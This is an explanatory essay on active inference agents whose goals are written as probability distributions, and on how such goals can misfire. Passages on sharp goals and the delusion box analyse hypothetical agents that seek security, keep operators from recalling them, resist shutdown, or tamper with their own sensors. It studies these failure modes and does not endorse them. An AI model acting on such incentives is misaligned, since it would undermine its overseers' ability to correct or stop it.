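# Agents whose goals are written as predictions: what can go wrong

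## How a goal can be written as a prediction

Most theories of rational action give an agent beliefs, which can be right or wrong about the world, and separate desires, which rank the ways the world could be. Economists and computer scientists usually express the beliefs as probabilities and the desires as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

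Active inference is a theory of perception and action, due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that has no separate utility function. Instead, it uses a second probability distribution, over what the agent might observe, and the agent acts to bring about the observations that this distribution makes likely. A goal is then a sort of forecast that the agent tries to fulfil. Beliefs and goals can therefore share most of their mathematics, even though, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*, beliefs are about what is true and goals are about what is good.

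### A creature and its world model

Suppose a creature dies if its body temperature strays far from 37°C. Its true bodily condition is a hidden state, which it cannot inspect directly. It receives an observation, a nerve signal that registers either "cold" or "fine" and is sometimes wrong. It has two possible actions, putting on a coat or doing nothing.

The creature's world model describes how hidden states, observations and actions are related, and it has two parts. The first links hidden states to observations. If the body is chilled, the signal registers "cold" with probability 0.9, and if the body is normal, with probability 0.1. The second links actions to later states. A chilled creature that puts on a coat is back to normal an hour later with probability 0.8, and one that does nothing recovers in that time with probability 0.4. The model can be wrong. If the coat is soaking wet, for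 example, the creature will still expect it to help. Levine's example is a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

In addition to the world model, the creature has a belief, which is its current probability that it is chilled. The belief changes with every new signal, while the world model stays fixed in this simple setting.

The world model doesn't rank 37°C above 30°C, so a creature with only this model would know what coats do but have no reason to wear one. Preferences are usually represented by a utility function, and a classical theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives a reason to use one. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never form a circle, and they don't flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly. Suppose also that mixing the same third gamble into two others in equal proportion doesn't change which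 of the two it prefers. Then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The function's zero point and unit can be chosen freely, like those of a temperature scale, and this freedom makes it possible to translate utilities into probabilities.

### Surprise and KL divergence

Translating a goal into a prediction uses a quantity called surprise. The surprise of an event is minus the logarithm of the probability that a distribution gave it, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. An event with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11 nats, the result of a fair coin toss has 0.69, and an event with probability 0.01 has 4.6. Surprise ranges from zero for a certain event to infinity for one the distribution ruled out. Because of the logarithm, the surprises of independent events add when their probabilities multiply. For example, two independent events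 with probability 0.1 have a surprise of 2.3 nats each, and the probability that both happen is 0.01, which gives a surprise of 4.6 nats.

"Surprise" is a technical term here and implies no feeling. It is always relative to a distribution, so the same signal can be far more surprising under one distribution than under another. Much of what follows depends on keeping track of which distribution is in use.

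Suppose the creature's signal registers "fine" nine days out of ten and "cold" on the rest. A creature that expects these frequencies will have an average surprise of 0.33 nats a day, the lowest possible average, because the signal is partly random. A creature that expects "fine" and "cold" equally often will average 0.69. The difference, 0.37 nats, is the KL divergence (named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), the average extra surprise from expecting one distribution when outcomes follow another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Swapping the distributions can change the result, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If the signals were fifty-fifty and the creature expected nine to one, the divergence would be 0.51 nats.

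A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Levine notes that the first stage of its training consists of reducing this kind of divergence, between the model's probabilities and those of human writing.

### From utility to probability and back

Suppose the creature has a perfect thermometer with three possible readings, 35, 37 and 39°C, and its utilities for them are 0, 4 and 1. We can turn these utilities into a goal distribution, g, by raising e to the power of each utility and dividing each result by the sum of all three, so that the probabilities add up to one.

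| Reading | Utility | e to the utility | g | log g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 0 | 1.0 | 0.017 | −4.07 |
| 37°C | 4 | 54.6 | 0.936 | −0.07 |
| 39°C | 1 | 2.7 | 0.047 | −3.07 |

The last column is the utility column with 4.07 subtracted from every entry. This loses nothing, because the zero point of utility was arbitrary. Active inference researchers call g the agent's "prior preferences".

Converting a goal distribution into utilities is easier than the reverse, because it only requires taking natural logarithms. If the three readings have probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, their utilities are −4.61, −0.11 and −2.41. As *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) points out, these utilities are all at or below zero because no probability exceeds one. Negative numbers can be avoided by adding 4.61 to each utility, which gives 0, 4.50 and 2.20.

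Maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising expected surprise against g. Suppose the coat leads to readings of 35, 37 and 39 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and doing nothing leads to 35 with probability 0.6 and 37 with probability 0.4. With the utilities in the table, the coat has an expected utility of 3.3 and doing nothing has 1.6. Measured against g, the coat has an expected surprise of 0.77 nats and doing nothing has 2.47, so the coat is better by 1.7 on both measures.

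*A conversion between utility and information* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) derives the logarithmic relation between reward and probability from three requirements. Rewards must be real numbers. They must add up, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant equals the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one has had the coffee. And one event must be more rewarding than another exactly when it is more probable. Only a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability meets all three. The third requirement matters most, and it is an assumption. The proof starts from a system whose probabilities already match its desires and works out how to convert one into the other. It gives no reason to think that they should match, and in a creature's ordinary forecasts they plainly do not, since a freezing night can be both likely and unwelcome.

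The conversion is therefore always available as notation, within limits. Levine states it for utilities that are bounded and depend only on observations, in a setting with finitely many possible observations. Ortega and Braun state theirs for any countable set of outcomes, but the total in the conversion has to be finite, and with infinitely many outcomes it may not be. (If infinitely many outcomes all have utility 0, the total is infinite and no probabilities come out.)

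Another limit is that a goal distribution over thermometer readings cannot distinguish wanting to be warm from wanting the thermometer to read "37". A creature with this goal could satisfy it equally well by holding a match to the thermometer. Some authors therefore put the distribution on hidden states, such as the creature's actual temperature. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) puts it on both observations and hidden states, over whole courses of events.

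Ortega and Braun's conversion contains a free scaling factor, whose inverse they call a temperature by analogy with physics. Halving all the utilities in the table before converting them gives 37°C a probability of only 0.74 under g, while doubling them gives it 0.997. All these distributions rank the coat above doing nothing, and the choice of scale makes no difference as long as the agent's score consists only of expected surprise. It does make a difference once the agent adds another term measured in nats. Active inference adds the value of information, and Sweeney and colleagues present the common unit as the feature that lets an agent sum the two. The spread of g therefore matters in a way it would not for an ordinary utility maximiser, because a flatter goal gives information relatively more weight.

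### How the creature perceives and plans

In active inference the creature uses surprise twice, once to revise its belief and once to choose what to do.

Suppose the creature starts the morning thinking there is a 20% chance that it is chilled, and then its noisy nerves register "cold". Under its world model, the probability of this signal was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the chilled case plus 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the normal case, or 0.26 in total, so the surprise is 1.35 nats. Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, divides 0.18 by 0.26 to give a new probability of 69% that the creature is chilled.

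With two hidden states this is trivial. The trouble is the total, 0.26, which requires a sum over every state the world could be in. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a small model with 80 unknown quantities that can each take ten values: the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. So the creature searches for a good belief instead of computing the exact one, and it needs a way to grade candidates that avoids the sum. Variational free energy is that grade. For a candidate belief q over hidden states z, after an observation x, it is

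F(q) = average under q of [ log q(z) − log p(x, z) ],

where p(x, z) is the probability the creature had given to that state and that observation together, here 0.18 and 0.08. A little algebra shows that F(q) also equals the KL divergence of the exact Bayesian answer from q, plus the surprise of the observation. The creature never has to know either of those two terms to compute their sum.

In the example, a creature that ignores the signal and stays at 20% has a free energy of 1.86 nats. Moving to 50% lowers it to 1.43, and moving to 69% lowers it to 1.35, which equals the surprise. No belief can lower it further, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. A creature that could hold only the beliefs "20%" and "50%" would settle on 50%, because its free energy is lower. A creature that could hold any belief would settle on 69%, which is Bayes's answer, so Bayes's rule is the special case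 in which the creature's beliefs are unrestricted.

Free energy can also be written as the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the creature's beliefs have moved from where they started, and the second measures how badly they fit the evidence. These terms are 0 and 1.86 for the stubborn creature, and 0.57 and 0.78 for the Bayesian one.

Planning uses a different measure. For each plan, the creature uses its world model to forecast what it would observe, then calculates how surprising those observations would be under the goal distribution, g. It subtracts a credit for what the plan is expected to reveal about hidden states. The result is the plan's expected free energy, and the creature favours plans for which it is low. Levine calls a goal "a prediction the agent works to make true". For example, cold is surprising under g even when the world model forecasts it with near certainty,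 so the creature puts on its coat.

### Two pictures of one agent

Levine compares the two kinds of agent, calling them the utility maximiser and the active predictor. Both start from the same world model.

| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A utility for each whole course of events | A goal distribution g over observations |
| Revising beliefs | Exact use of Bayes's rule | The available belief with the lowest variational free energy |
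| Choosing a plan | Highest expected utility | Lowest expected free energy |
| Information | Worth having if it improves later choices | Counts directly in a plan's score |

The second row is mostly about computing power. The classical picture assumes an agent that can carry out any calculation, however long, whereas the predictor is a model of an agent with limited computing power. But a utility maximiser could also approximate its belief updates and still keep its utility function.

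The last row is a real difference in what the agents do. A utility maximiser will check a thermometer if the reading might change its decision about the coat, and it has to think ahead to see whether it might. The predictor values checking the thermometer simply because the reading is informative, even if nothing it could learn would change what it does. Levine describes this as a substitute for thinking ahead that takes less computation.

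Without that credit, and with exact inference, the active predictor is a utility maximiser whose utility depends only on observations and adds up over time. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) said they had trained simulated agents without needing to invoke "reward, value or utility". They instead specified a distribution of desired states, which, by the conversion above, carries the same information as a reward function. De Vries sees an advantage in not having to design a separate reward, because the preferences are part of the agent's probabilistic model and the agent can partly learn them. But someone still has to get the preferences right, and a badly chosen g is as bad as a badly chosen utility. De Vries also acknowledges that the engineering case for active inference "remains largely unvalidated" beyond small experiments.

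### Where the idea came from

The idea that choosing and inferring might be one problem is older than active inference. Control engineers have long known that steering a linear system at the lowest quadratic cost is mathematically the same problem as estimating its path from noisy measurements. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) traces the idea from that result, through work on decision diagrams in the late 1980s, to the paper's own method.

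In planning as inference, which Hagai Attias and Marc Toussaint developed in the 2000s, the agent assumes that the goal is reached and infers which actions would explain that. KL control, which grew out of work by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emanuel Todorov in 2007, starts from how a system would drift if left alone. The controller minimises the cost of the states it passes through plus the KL divergence of its behaviour from that drift. The best controlled behaviour is the natural drift with each path reweighted by e to the power of minus its cost. This is the same conversion as in the creature's table, with cost as negative utility. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the same exponential to turn rewards into preferences, and identifies the drive to reduce uncertainty as the distinctive contribution of active inference.

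Friston came to similar mathematics from biology. His free energy principle, which dates from the mid-2000s, starts from the observation that a living thing can exist only in a narrow range of conditions. Friston and colleagues give the example of a fish out of water. A creature that stays alive keeps returning to a small set of states, so those states are highly probable for its kind, and leaving them is surprising. *Answering Schrödinger's question* concludes that the long-term need to survive becomes an immediate need to avoid surprise, with free energy as the version of surprise that an organism can compute. By 2012, *What is value* had set out an explicit method for replacing the cost functions of control theory with prior beliefs. The score for plans that includes credit for information followed in 2015. Kappen and colleagues regard Friston's earlier formulation as a special case of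 KL control in which costs never change and the time horizon is infinite.

Engineers need g only as a convenient way to write down a target. In Friston's biological argument, 37°C is both the temperature that a creature of this sort nearly always has and the temperature it ought to have, so a single probability can stand for either. Researchers disagree about whether a goal written this way is literally a belief. Even if it is only notation, the agent still handles two distributions of the same form, one for what it expects and one for what it is meant to bring about, and it might let one distort the other. Its expectations might also help to produce what it expects. The question is how representing goals and expectations in the same form affects the agent's picture of the world and the people who have to set or change its goals.

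## What a goal distribution tells an agent to do

An agent with a goal distribution g still needs a rule for choosing plans. It could pursue the outcome with the highest probability under g, or try to make each outcome happen about as often as g specifies. These rules can produce quite different behaviour. Expected free energy, the score used for plans in active inference, contains elements of both.

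### Two forms of expected free energy

For a plan with a single step, Levine defines expected free energy as

G = average of [ −log g(x) ] − I(z; x),

where x is the observation the plan will lead to and z is the hidden state at that moment. With several steps, the agent adds up the scores, and lower totals are better. The first term is the expected surprise measured against the goal. The second, I(z; x), is the mutual information between state and observation: the average number of nats by which the observation will reduce the agent's uncertainty about the state.

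A second form follows from a standard identity. The entropy of a distribution, H, is the average surprise of someone who expects exactly that distribution, so it measures how uncertain the outcome is. The information in an observation equals its entropy minus the average entropy it would still have for someone who knew the hidden state. Putting this into the definition gives

G = average of [ −log g(x) ] − H(x) + average of H(x | z).

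The first two terms are the average surprise from expecting g, minus the average surprise from expecting the agent's own forecast. That difference is a KL divergence, so

G = KL(forecast of x ‖ g) + average of H(x | z).

Active inference researchers call the KL divergence "risk" and the last term "ambiguity". *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) interprets the ambiguity term as a preference for states whose observations are easy to predict.

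Suppose the creature knows that it is chilled. If it puts on the coat, it will still be chilled in an hour with probability 0.2. Its nerve is wrong one time in ten, so the nerve will register "cold" with probability 0.26. If the creature does nothing, these two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.58. Let g assign probability 0.9 to "fine" and 0.1 to "cold".

| | Coat | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise against g | 0.68 | 1.38 |
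| Information | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| **Surprise minus information** | **0.43** | **1.02** |
| KL divergence from g | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Divergence plus ambiguity** | **0.43** | **1.02** |

The two forms agree, apart from rounding. Doing nothing is a little more informative, because the creature is less sure of the outcome, but the coat still scores much better. Ambiguity is the same for both plans because the nerve is equally unreliable in both states. If a different coat warmed the creature just as well but numbed the nerve, so that it fired at random, ambiguity would rise to 0.69 nats and the total to 1.20, and the creature would prefer to stay cold.

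How much the information term matters depends on the setting. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that in linear systems with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, every plan yields the same amount of information, so the term gives the agent no reason to explore.

The two forms are equal only if g is a distribution over observations, as in *EcoNet* (2025), a system that plans household energy use. Other authors define g over hidden states and add the same ambiguity term. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) shows that the resulting sum is an upper bound on the observation-based score. For example, if g gives a normal body a probability of 0.9, the coat's KL divergence is 0.04 nats over body states. It is only 0.02 nats when the predicted nerve signals are compared with those the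 goal implies, because noise in the nerve makes the two distributions more similar.

### Maximising and matching

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of objective. An "evidence" objective maximises the average of log g, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility. A "divergence" objective minimises the KL divergence between the agent's forecast and g. By the algebra above, that divergence is the expected surprise minus the entropy of the forecast. An agent with a divergence objective therefore favours the same outcomes as one with an evidence objective, but also favours keeping its future uncertain.

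Millidge and colleagues used a goal distribution with two humps, centred on 1 and 4, in a numerical example. The forecast collapsed into a narrow spike at the goal distribution's highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under the divergence objective. The two objectives coincide if g has a single sharp peak.

They argue that trying to match a goal distribution makes an agent curious. The entropy of an observation consists of the information it carries about hidden states plus leftover noise, so an agent that tries to keep its observations varied will also seek out informative ones. A maximising agent has no such incentive unless someone adds it. Expected free energy is the matching objective with a penalty for the noise, so the agent gets credit only for uncertainty that its observations will resolve.

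### How a tolerance becomes a quota

Suppose someone gives a delivery drone a goal distribution with probability 0.9 on "on time" and 0.1 on "late", intending only to allow an occasional late parcel. The drone can deliver every parcel on time and always detects when a parcel arrives.

| Share of parcels on time | Expected surprise | Entropy | KL divergence from g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
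| 90% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

A maximising drone tries only to reduce expected surprise, so it delivers every parcel on time, while a matching drone tries to reduce the KL divergence, so it holds back one parcel in ten, treating the late deliveries its designer would tolerate as a quota.

Expected free energy gives the same result here as matching, because the drone sees the outcome perfectly, so ambiguity is zero and only the KL divergence remains. In the information form, the drone randomises its own behaviour and then gets credit for finding out what it did. When the drone is on time 90% of the time, this credit is 0.33 nats and cancels the expected surprise.

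The size of the quota depends on the scale of the utilities, which would make no difference to a maximiser. Doubling the utilities changes g to 0.988 and 0.012, and the drone then delays about one parcel in eighty.

Millidge and colleagues see a similar pattern in people. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the worse option about a tenth of the time, although they would earn more by never picking it. Psychologists call this probability matching and have often treated it as irrational. Millidge and colleagues suggest that people are minimising a divergence, and that the extra exploration helps in environments that change. This explanation also assumes that people's goal distribution over the options copies the pay-off rates. If their goal were instead to be paid 90% of the time, they would match it exactly by always choosing the better option.

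The quota arises in its pure form when the agent can randomise its policy and fully observe the outcome. Sensor noise can remove it. If the drone's arrival sensor wrongly registers "late" for a tenth of punctual parcels, a drone that is always on time already observes its goal distribution, so it has no reason to delay any parcels.

Many implementations also avoid the quota by scoring fixed sequences of actions one at a time. "Deliver on time" scores 0.11 and "deliver late" scores 2.30, and choosing at random between them doesn't improve either score. But the result still depends on how the drone chooses. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the usual procedure, which gives each sequence a probability proportional to e to the power of minus its score. (They also include a term for how well the sequence fits past observations, which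 is the same for both sequences here.) The resulting probabilities are exactly 0.9 and 0.1. If the drone takes the more probable sequence, every parcel is on time. If it draws a sequence at random with these probabilities, one parcel in ten is late again. In their experiments, Torresan and colleagues had the agent take the action whose sequences had the highest total probability.

Scoring fixed sequences also does not stop an agent from preferring gambles that arise in the world itself. Suppose one route is always punctual and another runs through a valley where wind delays one flight in ten. If the drone will see the outcome, the valley route scores 0 and the punctual route scores 0.11. The drone picks the lower score, so it flies through the valley.

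Engineers also have a good reason to give up fixed sequences of actions. A planner restricted to them cannot evaluate "enter, then go left or right depending on which passage is open", as Nuijten and de Vries (2026) point out in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*. They built a maze in which an agent can settle for a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1. To get the larger reward, it must visit a cue that reveals the goal's location and then find its way from a random position. The planners that solved the maze both sought information and let later actions depend on earlier events.

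An agent that plans this way might not need a random number generator to fill its quota. Levine's formula scores each step by its overall forecast, so the drone could fill the quota by delivering late whenever an order number ends in 7. This rule would not improve the score if the planner scored each branch separately, after taking the order number into account.

### Outcomes with probability zero

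A designer who dislikes the quota can put nearly all the probability on the desired outcome, but this leaves very small probabilities for the others. Setting any of these to zero is dangerous, because an outcome with probability zero has infinite surprise, so a plan with any chance of producing it gets an infinitely bad score.

If the designer gives "crash" a probability of zero, any flight with some risk of crashing scores infinity. If every flight carries some risk, the drone has no reason to prefer a careful flight to a reckless one. If staying on the ground carries no risk, the drone never takes off. These preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that preferences should not flip abruptly when a probability changes slightly.

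The usual fix is to replace zero with a small positive number. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes adding a tiny constant inside the logarithm, and the "hard" goals that Torresan and colleagues tested have probabilities close to zero everywhere except at the target. This keeps the score finite, but choosing the constant becomes a value judgement. If a drone's designer gives a crash a probability of one in a million, a crash scores 13.7 nats worse than an on-time delivery, while a late delivery scores 2.2 nats worse. The drone will then treat a crash as only about six times as bad as a late parcel, which the designer surely didn't intend.

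To make a crash a million times as bad as a late parcel, the designer would need a probability with roughly 950,000 zeros after the decimal point. In practice, the designer could store such a number only as a logarithm, which is a utility. The designer could instead shrink the gap between "on time" and "late" until a crash is a million times worse than a late parcel. But "on time" and "late" would then be nearly equally probable under g, so a drone that matches g would deliver almost half its parcels late.

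Some versions of active inference also derive g partly from the world model, which limits the goals a designer can write at all.

### Sharp goals and the drive to secure them

A sharply peaked goal also gives the agent more reason to make sure of the outcome. Suppose a drone delivers 10% of its parcels late. If g assigns a probability of 0.9 to on-time delivery and 0.1 to late delivery, the drone already matches its goal and gains nothing by improving. If g instead gives late delivery a probability of one in a million, the drone's KL divergence is 1.06 nats. Cutting late deliveries to 1% lowers this to 0.08, and cutting them to 0.1% lowers it to 0.006. Each further improvement brings a smaller gain, but the drone keeps gaining until only one parcel in a million is late. It could reduce late deliveries with a spare battery, a second drone, or a way to keep the operator from recalling it.

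This is a case of instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes as the idea that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of others. Its examples include self-preservation, resources and keeping one's options open, and it classes many of them as power-seeking. The idea applies to all utility maximisers. A maximiser that cared only about punctuality would want more certainty, however flat its g was, if it had to give up nothing to get it. The sharpness of g matters when the agent has to trade punctuality against something else, such as effort or information. It matters even more for a matching agent, because a soft goal gives it a point at which extra security stops being worthwhile. The quota, though wasteful, therefore limits how much security the agent will seek.

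Whether such an agent resists being switched off depends on how the steps after shutdown are scored. If it expects to keep receiving observations that are improbable under g, shutdown scores badly and the agent has a reason to prevent it. If scoring stops at shutdown, the agent might prefer to be switched off. This is because, with finitely many possible observations, neither the KL divergence nor the ambiguity can be negative, so each further step increases the total it minimizes or leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to all the utilities can change which plan is best unless every plan has the same length, as in Levine's setting.

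Active inference also has a more direct link to these drives. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence later states. Millidge and colleagues derive a generalised form of it from the divergence objective, after extending that objective to cover past as well as future observations. Kapelko assigns each of six commonly cited instrumental goals to curiosity, empowerment or both. Resource acquisition counts as empowerment, for example, and self-preservation as both. This classification is weak evidence, because Kapelko includes curiosity and empowerment in the definition of an agent and doesn't test the classification on any actual agent. The link is clearer for information, because expected free energy directly rewards gaining it.

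It isn't clear that sharp goals improve performance. Torresan and colleagues note that the choice of preference distribution has received hardly any attention, and they trained simulated agents to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents had sharp, or "hard", goals, and others had soft goals that spread the probability over several squares. Some also had a separate intermediate goal for each step. Agents with hard intermediate goals did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, though they learned less about how their actions worked. Without intermediate goals, soft-goal agents did marginally better than hard-goal agents, reaching the target 15% of the time against 14.2%. These are small differences in a tiny world, but they don't support the idea that a sharper goal is always better.

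### Tampering with the senses

If g is a distribution over observations, an agent can satisfy it by controlling what it observes, as the creature could by holding a match to its thermometer. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), using a hypothetical device they called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and at first it passes every observation through unchanged. At each step, the agent can program the box to change the incoming observation into any other.

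Ring and Orseau's agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. No real computer could run AIXI. One variant seeks a goal defined by its observations and prefers to reach it quickly, because each step of delay halves the goal's value. Suppose the box could produce the right observations in three steps, while getting them without the box would take ten. By their argument, the agent will use the box once it assigns a probability greater than 1 in 128 to the box existing.

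A second variant gets a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it thinks a box probably exists, it programs the box to output something simple, so that its predictions are always correct from then on. This resembles the dark-room objection, and the information term is one of the standard replies to that objection. A reward-seeking agent also uses the box, to show itself the maximum reward. An agent that seeks only knowledge does not use it, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

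Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", and most are not full proofs. The arguments also assume that the agent has explored enough to know about the box. But the reasoning is simple and carries over to active inference. If the creature could jam its nerve so that it always registered "fine", its expected free energy would be 0.11, compared with 0.43 for putting on the coat. It would lose the information the nerve provides, but that information is worth only 0.25 nats. A plan without tampering can score below 0.11 only if its observations match g closely and contain little noise. Sharpening g lowers the score for jamming the nerve even further, which strengthens the incentive to tamper.

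Tampering can also lead an agent to seek security. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau allow the environment to rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box then has nothing left to gain except remaining unmodified, and under some simplifying conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. The goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and Ring and Orseau mention that it could find one by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

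Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that the goal should be defined over states in the agent's model of the world rather than its observations. The agent learns the model from experience, finds whatever in it fits a description the designer supplied, such as a particular person's health, and calculates utility from that. With a goal of this kind, the creature gains nothing by jamming the nerve, because its model predicts that its body will stay cold.

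Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples. In the simpler one, a hidden switch keeps its setting for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores a point whenever its action correctly predicts the next setting, and it can override its own sensor. With the sensor working, the agent is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the other, so it averages 0.875 points per step. If it overrides the sensor, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

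The reply removes the main motive for tampering. The examples are less convincing evidence that such an agent will want to keep its senses working, because in both the agent earns utility by knowing the state of the world. An agent that wants to be warm needs its senses only if they might change what it does. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe. He also acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof, and that the designer's description might not match anything in the learned model.

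The model also has to be accurate. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and argues that bad models cause much simpler failures than self-delusion. He is right, but an agent that misunderstood its own sensors could still deceive itself by accident. And if the goal depends on what people value, the agent may be able to change what they value. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls this corrupting the reward generator, and proposes judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another.

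Active inference has a further difficulty, because moving g to hidden states leaves the ambiguity term in place. Suppose the creature's goal assigns probability 0.9 to a normal body. Putting on the coat then scores 0.04 for divergence and 0.33 for ambiguity, or 0.37 in total. If the creature also jams its nerve, its observations become perfectly predictable, the ambiguity disappears and the score falls to 0.04. A planner that scores fixed sequences of actions won't count the main drawback of a jammed nerve, which is that the creature can no longer tell when it needs the coat. Hibbard's agents do count this kind of harm, because they work out how each future observation would change their next action. An active inference agent would need to plan in the same way, or its goal would need to include a working nerve.

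## Whether a goal written as a prediction is a belief

Active inference researchers often call the goal distribution g a "prior belief". It is a belief in the Bayesian sense, because it is a probability distribution. In everyday speech, a belief is something a person ought to give up when the evidence goes against it. Whether g is also a belief in this sense depends on how the agent works, and people have described at least three different designs as having goals that are predictions.

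### Three designs

In the simplest design, which we can call a separate goal, the agent keeps its goal g separate from its world model. The two have the same mathematical form, but evidence about the world changes only the world model. The standard computer implementations of active inference work like this, as Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Tables A and B hold the two parts of the world model, and table C holds the preferences. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red and explores a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red, stored in C, does not change.

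In a second design, the optimistic model, the agent has only one model, and the goal is a prior inside it. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes preferences as a prior that "biases the agent's model of its environment", so that moving into preferred states looks less surprising. A hungry animal with an optimistic model predicts a full stomach. Its empty stomach produces a prediction error, and because the animal doesn't revise the prediction, it can remove the error only by eating.

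A goal written as a prediction works only if experience barely changes the prediction. Suppose the creature expects its nerve to register "fine" on 90% of days, but only 40 of the next 100 days are "fine". If its expectation has the weight of 10 earlier days of experience, it drops to 45%, and the creature now aims to be warm on only half as many days as before. If it has the weight of 10,000 days, it drops only to 89.5%, and the creature still has a reason to act. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel avoided this problem in their 2009 simulations by first showing their agents the correct sequence of events, then letting them act to reproduce what they had learned to expect.

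In the third design, acting on forecasts, the agent's predictions of its own behaviour drive its motors. According to one theory of movement, the brain raises an arm by predicting the signals that a raised arm would send, and reflexes then contract the muscles until those signals arrive. The prediction is about the agent's next movement and needn't be optimistic. If a creature predicted from habit that it would stay in bed, it would do so, and its prediction would be correct. This design therefore raises the problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

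| Design | What happens when the world doesn't match | Objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Separate goal | The agent looks for a better plan | Quotas, infinite scores, tampering with the senses |
| Optimistic model | The agent acts, or loses its goal, or misreads the evidence | Wishful thinking, and goals that evidence erodes |
| Acting on forecasts | The motors carry out the forecast | Self-fulfilling predictions, including bad ones |

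The dark-room objection applies to agents that minimise surprise relative to their own forecasts, so it is a problem for a single model whose priors are not stubborn. Performative prediction can arise without any of these designs, because a forecast can change what happens even if the forecaster has no goal.

One agent can combine several designs. Standard active inference scores each plan against a separate g, converts the scores into probabilities that the agent will follow each plan, and then acts on those probabilities. In a 2022 textbook that Junker and colleagues quote, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that an agent's preference for one plan over another becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do". This fairly describes the plan probabilities, which are forecasts of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that g is also a forecast.

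### Christiano's two algorithms

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two algorithms that people might describe as minimising prediction error. In algorithm A, the agent translates its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its other beliefs to fit them, and then acts as it expects to act. In algorithm B, the agent plans ahead to reduce prediction error in its future observations. It might read a textbook to improve its predictions, or lock itself in a dark room, where there is little to predict. Christiano thinks B is much more complicated to implement than A, even though it may sound simpler.

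He calls A an implementation detail because it amounts to forming beliefs independently and then acting to get what one wants. Suppose the creature knows that it is chilled and thinks it equally likely that it will put on its coat or do nothing. It then adopts the optimistic belief that it will be back to normal in an hour. The probability of this is 0.8 with the coat and 0.4 without it, so Bayes's rule raises the probability that the creature is about to put on the coat from 50% to 67%. The creature then puts on the coat because it expects to, just as a utility maximiser would put it on.

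The equivalence depends on two conditions. First, the agent must start with neutral expectations about its own actions or correct for the ones it has. If the creature seldom wears a coat and starts with a 10% expectation of wearing one, the same calculation raises that to only 18%. It then leaves the coat off because it expected to, although wearing it would double its chance of being warm. Second, the creature must know that it is chilled, as the example assumed. If it were unsure, the optimistic belief would make it more confident that it had been warm all along, which is wishful thinking.

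Planning as inference can avoid this if the agent treats the goal as a temporary supposition and drops it once it has inferred an action. Its beliefs about the world then stay the same. But *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that when there are several desirable outcomes, an agent that chooses which one to suppose purely by how desirable it is ignores whether it can achieve that outcome.

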